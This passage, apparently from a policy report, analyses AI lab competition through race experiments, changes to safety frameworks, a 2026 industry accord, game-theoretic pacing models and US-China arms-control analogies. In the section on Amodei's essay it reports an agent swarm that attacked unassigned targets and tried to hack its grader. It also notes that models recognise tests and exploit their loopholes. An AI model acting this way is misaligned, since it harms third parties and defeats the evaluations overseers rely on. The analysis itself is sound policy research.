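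The experiment can show how people's choices varied during a competition, but not whether competition makes them take more risks than they would alone, because every participant had a rival. The patterns are also only associations, because each player's move depends on both players' earlier moves.

The experiment also differs from the feared AI disaster in who bears the risk. An Unsafe player endangered only their own earnings, and a careful player was safe. If a developer lost control of a very powerful AI, careful competitors would suffer too. Selfish players should take more risks in that situation, because caution no longer protects them and some of the harm falls on others. But many people are reluctant to hurt others, and they might cooperate more readily if one mistake could ruin both players. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

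### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han were both part of the team. The models differed far more from one another than the risk levels had made people differ:

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
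| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but hardly reacted to its opponent. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for humans and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 reacted mainly to the rules, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12–15% of the time at every level of risk.

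Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious, and others that the executive liked risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. An AI agent that makes such decisions for a company may therefore take about as much risk as its instructions imply, whatever the competition is like.

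In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although some formal models predict that it would. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, and each combination of language model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. That model is not among the seven in the table, some of which are much more capable. The test shows that a model can produce plausible moves without following the race, so its moves alone are poor evidence of strategy. Under the same payoffs, Unsafe play still ranged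 from 17% to 83%, so the incentives in a race do not by themselves determine how careful a competitor will be.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The players most consistently responded to a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. Two leading labs' frontier safety frameworks also depend on what rivals do. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and which safeguards it will then apply.

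Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. The company said the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive,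 speaking to *TIME*, questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies were finished. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards might also be impossible for any company to put in place alone. RAND had described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

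Anthropic now divides its safety measures into those it will take regardless of others and those it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
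| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

To count as "highly capable", a model must be able, roughly, to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security.

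The table has no row for a close race against a less careful rival, the case in which formal models usually predict the most pressure to cut safety. In April Anthropic partly filled this gap by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, a statement that remains in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The wording leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time, when the pressure would be greatest.

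### How critics read the change

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund show that Anthropic's earlier commitments were weaker than they seemed. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but that people could easily get the impression it had bound itself.

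The biggest change was the starting point. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic moved protection against theft by state hackers from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. It did not remove any safeguard already in place.

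Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also regret losing the signal a pause would have sent. Governments might act if a leading lab stopped work because it thought its technology was too dangerous, but a published report admitting high risk would attract less attention. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

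They nonetheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular reports on risk, including from some models that Anthropic uses only internally, but the company still largely judges its own progress.

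### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI adopted a narrower exception in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area such as biological weapons if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI said the last condition was meant to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

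The argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards is that once a rival has released a system that can help people build weapons, those safeguards can prevent less of the total harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause that allows this as a way to respond to changes at the frontier of AI.

If OpenAI follows its conditions, the clause limits how far standards can fall. Two companies with the same rule couldn't keep lowering each other's standards, since each would have to stay safer than the other. But a single careless developer could lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. A company that wants to relax its safeguards also has a reason to conclude that the added risk is small. Williams and Freund make this criticism of Anthropic's old exception, and it applies equally to OpenAI's. The clause permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards,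 but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

According to Fortune (2025), some specialists praised OpenAI for publishing its updated framework voluntarily and defining risks more clearly, while others were concerned. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. The new framework has no "medium" category and allows the release of a model with "High" capability if OpenAI judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

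### Changes to testing schedules

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the same update appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A lab racing its rivals would be expected to shorten its reviews. OpenAI said in its announcement that it needed automated tests that could keep up with more frequent improvements to its models, some of which did not require a major new round of training. It also said that experts would continue to examine some models in depth. Competition may be one reason for the faster releases, but OpenAI did not name it as a reason for changing the tests.

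In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring a comprehensive assessment of a model after every six months of accumulated improvements instead of every three. It explained in its record of changes that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been developing better tests, and it did not cite competition from rivals. The change may still have been a concession to speed, but the stated reason is plausible, since a weak test repeated every three months can miss the same danger each time.

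### When companies add safeguards

Some developers have become more careful as competition has grown. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 safety policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Governments in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks in writing legal requirements.

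Companies have also taken precautions that put them at some disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its more capable models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that the models had crossed the threshold for requiring these protections. Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some other developers have built filters similar to Anthropic's.

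These precautions probably did not cause any company to lose its place in the race. Anthropic described the burden of its protections as reasonable and doubted that stricter ones would be practical without collective action. The examples therefore fit the theory that companies will add safeguards when the burden is small enough. They don't show what a lab would do if safety required it to stop for six months while a rival caught up.

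A reputation for caution can also be valuable. A PC Gamer headline described Anthropic's promise to pause as "defining", and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company when it withdrew the promise. The risk of losing trust gives a company some reason to keep its promises, but it was not enough to stop Anthropic from withdrawing this one.

### The limits of voluntary measures

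The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. It also warns that a developer can lose customers by testing for longer.

It is hard to tell how much these voluntary measures achieve. The frameworks describe what companies plan to do, so their growing number is weak evidence that the plans reduce risk. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few numerical benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence. Safety tests have also become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a company could follow its framework and still miss a dangerous capability.

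Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may come first. The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure competitive pressure, since the clearest proof that a lab had taken too few precautions would be an accident.

### Was competition the cause?

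Anthropic's change is the best documented case of a lab weakening a safety commitment and citing its competitors, but it doesn't show how much competition contributed. The company gave several reasons, and some would have applied even without rivals. Its scientists would still have struggled to interpret the biological tests, and it still couldn't have achieved the highest level of security. A company with no competitors might have revised the same promises, perhaps more slowly.

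The reasons companies give for their decisions are weak evidence of their motives. A company that finds a promise too burdensome may blame its rivals so that backing out looks forced. Another may act because of competition but give a technical reason. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, because they see the published policies but rarely the arguments that produced them.

The timing also provides little evidence about the effect of competition. From 2023 to 2026, AI became more capable, competition intensified, and American politics turned against regulation. Any of these could explain why a lab weakened a commitment. Over the same period, more companies adopted safety frameworks and some added safeguards, so someone who counted only those cases could conclude that competition makes labs more careful.

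Anthropic changed its policy because it expected a careless rival to overtake it, though by its own account that situation had "not yet arisen." Dafoe's account of competition between states would suggest similar behavior. Better information about rivals might therefore affect a lab's promises even before the rivals themselves change.

Researchers could test the effect of competition more directly. In a new version of the experiment, some participants could develop the technology alone, with the same risks and rewards for speed but no rival. If they played Unsafe less often than those in pairs, the rival would be the likely reason. To study companies, researchers would need to know when each lab began and finished its safety tests. They could then check whether labs spent less time on testing when a competitor was about to release a model, and whether this still held for models of similar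 capability.

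## Can competing AI firms slow down together?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development on its own because it expected careless rivals to continue. Seven months later, its chief executive proposed that the leading companies slow down together. Several rivals agreed within days, but by early December they still had no common limit on the speed of development.

### From Amodei's essay to the White House Accord

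Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing, and it would not mean halting training. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

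Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from them. Dafoe had suggested that much safety work might have to wait until powerful systems exist, and Amodei believes that point has now come. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

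His plan has three steps. Each company would first let outside evaluators such as METR check its safety practices, with the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

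Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported a slowdown, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as a supporter. These endorsements required little of the companies. As ABC News points out, any lab could slow down at any time, but Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and the White House did not want to lose ground to China.

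On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Gan describes the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
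2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open turning the four layers into law later.

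By November Amodei was asking for that law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation based on five principles. Three of the principles, risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, overlap with the accord. The other two go beyond it. One would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and the other would pace the frontier as a whole. He still opposed a complete stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

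### What would a limit measure?

Companies can't keep to a common limit unless they agree on how to measure progress. In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given part of a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it typically gives the correct one a probability of a quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

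Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures. He conceded that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The same article quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on chips would not address.

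On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argue for limits because even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if people could no longer understand it.

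Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but argued that a limit based on loss would leave out much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Loss describes a model before that stage, so a lab that had reached the limit could leave its base model unchanged, move its chips to reinforcement learning, and keep producing more capable AI with the same official score.

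Loss also depends on the text used in the test, so a common limit would be meaningful only if the labs used the same text. The exchange was still a concession, because both companies published figures that labs normally keep secret. But they had not yet agreed on what to measure or where to set the limit.

### Who would write the rules, and would they be legal?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Fudenberg and Koh note that other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established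 firms.

How much a limit would protect the leading lab depends on its form. A cap that stops every lab at the same level of capability would hurt the leader most, because the others would catch up while it waits. The leader would keep its lead under a speed limit that slows every lab to the same pace. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which fits a speed limit better than a cap. Critics who object that limits protect the leader therefore have more reason to suspect a speed limit. Their objection is a good argument for having legislators set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit would be a mistake.

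An agreement between rivals to slow down may also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors agree to compete less, and a promise to release better products more slowly looks like one. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The two statements are compatible because a company can improve its own safeguards on its own but can't so easily agree with rivals to slow down.

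Gan points to US Department of Justice guidance on joint research and standards development. Qualifying projects get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan thinks this supports treating safety standards and research pacing differently from deals on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm he cites. Pachocki's version, in which each lab adopts the limits individually, might be legally safer, but companies that meet to decide the limits would still be coordinating.

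### When pacing pays

Even if an agreement to slow down is legal, each company will be tempted to break it. Fudenberg and Koh modelled when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their model lets the firms watch each other and change speed at any moment, unlike the static race models, in which each team chooses once.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at some hazard rate. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller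 rate *b*.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *h*, and both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at *a* − *b*. With future profits discounted at rate *r*, racing forever is worth

1 / (*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*))

times a year's current profit. If both advance at speed *g* and stay at the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*a* − *b*), but there is no hazard. Pacing forever is worth

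1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the danger it avoids, *h*, is at least as great as the profit growth it gives up, (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

If *g* = 0.5, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, with time in years, the hazard has to reach 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year, or about a 5% annual chance of disaster. Below that level, both firms earn more by racing, although a hazard of 0.05 would mean a 39% chance of disaster over ten years. The firms accept this much risk because a disaster costs them only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the rest of society's losses would pace more readily.

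### Why a better joint outcome isn't enough

Now let the hazard be 0.10 and the discount rate 0.15. Both firms clearly prefer pacing together to racing together. But suppose each had to choose one course and keep to it forever, whatever the other did. These would be their payoffs, in years of current profit:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 3.3, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, 3.3 | 6.7, 6.7 |

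Competing AI firms face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that races against a patient rival doubles its payoff, because the profit from its growing lead outweighs the danger it creates. The patient firm faces the same danger and also loses business.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can escape the dilemma because each can respond to the other's moves. If B starts racing as soon as A does, A never builds a lead and gets 6.7 instead of the 10 it would have had by pacing, so it has no reason to start. In one version of this strategy, both firms race forever once either stops pacing. In a more forgiving version, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and then both can pace again.

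The outcome depends on the hazard:

| Hazard *h* | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 0.15 | Pacing, but no longer racing at all times |

The upper cutoff is the point at which restraint becomes worthwhile even if the rival never slows down. If a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races stays at the threshold for a short time, it gives up profit at a rate of (1 − *g*)*a*, or 0.15, because its own capability grows more slowly. But it avoids the hazard *h*. If both firms slow down, each gives up only 0.05, because it gains 0.10 from its rival's slower progress. Between the cutoffs, restraint is therefore worthwhile for the pair but not for a firm acting alone.

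Public statements like those of September can make a difference in this middle range. Either outcome can sustain itself there, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Below the lower cutoff, a promise to pace would not hold even if everyone meant it at the time. (If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace *h* with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally attractive.)

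Nobody knows how great the danger is, so companies act on their own estimates. A joint slowdown holds only if every firm prefers it to all of them racing, so one developer that considers the danger negligible can restart the race, however worried the others are. Meta signed the accord a month after its chief executive called for actions to accelerate American innovation.

Delay also makes pacing harder to start. Models already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety work catches up. With a hazard of 0.10 and the other numbers above, two tied firms would pause if they were up to about 1.6 years of full-speed progress above the threshold. At that limit, the pause would last more than three years. Firms further above the threshold would rather race, even though both would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

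Faster safety research helps firms pace but doesn't guarantee that they will. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the firms give up less by staying at the threshold, and the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

### Hidden progress

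The threat to respond works only if firms notice when a rival speeds up. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm can race unseen during the delay. Once its rival notices, both race at the same speed, so the cheater keeps its lead.

Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can still hold. With the same example:

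| Hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 10 | 1 year |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing. If labs kept their AI systems hidden for a year, the hazard would have to reach about 0.06 instead of 0.05 to justify pacing, a fairly small difference. But this probably understates the problem for AI labs. Labs in the model have a fixed maximum speed, whereas a real lab whose AI does research could accelerate in secret. The model also treats hidden systems as harmless until their release, although a lab could lose control of one it uses only internally.

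Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, and mention embedded evaluators as one way to do this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs disclose how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A rival that saw such figures every month would be much more likely to notice an acceleration than one that waited for the next product.

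An evaluator shortens the delay only if rivals learn what it finds, and Anthropic kept key evidence out of METR's published report. To check that labs are slowing down together, an evaluator might not need to publish such evidence. It could tell the other parties whether a lab had kept to the limit without explaining how the lab trains its models.

Disclosure looks less helpful in the static race models, because two teams that learn they are close in the race may cut safety drastically. Those teams have no agreement to protect and no later chance to respond. Disclosure is more likely to help once firms have agreed on a limit, because each can see whether the others are keeping to it.

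### What drives three labs to race

Gan asks how much slower labs would go under a common rule, and which incentives make them race. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. More of this research shortens the period, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

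The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level.

Most of the inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The number of labs, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would lead them to do so. The model therefore doesn't discover that racing takes 18 months. It estimates how the same labs would behave under other incentives:

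| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab also counts the danger it creates for its rivals | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving first doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that delays takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

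A lab demands a much larger safety gain to delay for another month alone than to delay together with its rivals. Under a common rule, delay leaves every lab's chance of winning the prize unchanged and only postpones future profits, so the labs accept another month if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab acting alone removes only its own third of the hazard but bears the full cost of its delay, so it demands three times as much, or 0.75 points. The risk of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, bringing the total to about 8.3.

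The contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the difference disappears, but if he first makes each lab count the danger to its rivals, removing the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other, since a lab that ignores most of the danger is also more willing to run risks for the prize. With an assumed 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared danger explains more than half.

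Other assumptions matter as much. If being early helps half as much in the contest, the racing labs take about 29 months and the risk is 49%. The 69 months under a common rule come from an extreme policy in which labs almost stop capability research. The labs in Gan's model care only about what they will own at the end, so they lose no revenue by waiting. Amodei has proposed gaining a year or two, which is closer to the last row of the table. In that row, a one-year delay lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, which is still very high.

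### One careful lab

Gan also calculates what happens if one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace. The other two respond by cutting their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Most of it comes from the careful lab no longer adding its own third of the danger, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not reacted.

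Slowing down alone helps even less in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a firm that slows down while its rival races ahead doesn't reduce it at all. Which model is closer to reality depends on where a disaster would come from. One fewer reckless lab helps if several labs could each lose control of their AI, but if the danger comes mainly from whichever lab is furthest ahead, a careful lab makes a difference only while it leads.

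Amodei thinks a responsible company can have more influence than this. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Neither model includes this effect. It is plausible for safeguards that a rival can add without falling behind, but it seems much less likely to persuade a rival to slow down. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

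### Would the accord slow the race?

Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race in his model. Each lab can still choose its research share, and speed brings the same advantages as before. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each company decide how fast to move.

The accord could lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, raising every lab's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk stays that high partly because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the risk would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the faster race would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

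Gan's model can't be used to judge how well the audits would work, and it leaves out their possible role in sustaining a voluntary limit. In that model, labs choose their speeds once and can't punish a rival that breaks a pledge, so a voluntary limit is bound to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to cheating, and a voluntary limit can survive if they detect it soon enough. If the companies later agreed on a limit, outside evaluators set up under the accord could detect cheating. But the accord doesn't require the evaluators to publish their results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

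Gan proposes complete openness as an alternative to a common rule. If every lab immediately published all its findings, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase the danger for every lab, including itself. In his model, the labs then slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice labs publish late and keep some of their work private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

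Foreign rivals would also limit what an American agreement could achieve. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese developers kept their pace while the American labs slowed down, they would reach each level of capability about seven months after the Americans would have at full speed. An agreement among American companies could therefore delay the frontier by about seven months at most, less than the year or two that Amodei wants. The delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, or if Chinese developers slow down too.

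## Can the United States and China agree on limits?

Delaying the most capable AI by a year or two would probably require both the United States and China to slow down. In September 2026 their governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents, but their announcements included no limit on development. Research on war and arms control suggests that states may fail to agree on restraint even when both would gain from it, because they can't believe each other's promises or can't accept the inspections.

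### Promises that nobody has to keep

War destroys things both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments that understand this still go to war. Sometimes they misjudge each other, because each has a reason to bluff about its strength. Even with better information, they can fail to reach a settlement because one of them can't make a believable promise. No authority can hold a state to its word, so others will trust a promise only if they expect keeping it to be in the state's interest. That interest can disappear when power shifts.

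Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 now and another 100 in five years. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war today. The winner would take both amounts, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A. But State B is growing stronger, and in five years A's chance of winning will be only 20%. B will then need to offer A only what A could get by fighting, 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Even if B gives A everything today, peace is worth only 110 to A, so A attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 100 now and 35 later, but A knows that B will have no need to hand over the 35. If A's chance were going to fall only to 50%, B would later have to give it 40. Peace could then be worth 140 to A, and A would not attack.

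AI could give one country a decisive advantage over the other. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal only once the United States is clearly winning. By then China could do little if the United States broke its promises, so it has reason to doubt the offer now. The United States has a similar worry about pausing. If China caught up during the pause, the United States would lose the lead that gave China a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

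Fearon also discussed concessions that change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, and Finland refused partly because it feared that giving them up would make it easier for him to demand more. Giving up AI progress could have the same effect, because a country that falls a year behind to honour one agreement will negotiate the next from a weaker position.

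This problem is more serious the further power would shift, so it would be less serious if Fearon is right that AGI could not reliably disarm a nuclear state. Moving in small steps can also limit the damage from a broken promise. If both sides review a limit every three months and can tell whether the other has kept to it, neither can fall far behind before it responds.

### Inspections that reveal too much

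Two states that arm against each other often end up no safer, so they could save a lot of money by agreeing to build less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom do so because of inspections. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is complying, but what they see may also help a rival attack it.

They found this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. By their estimate, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had some reason to fear United Nations inspections, since American intelligence used them to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

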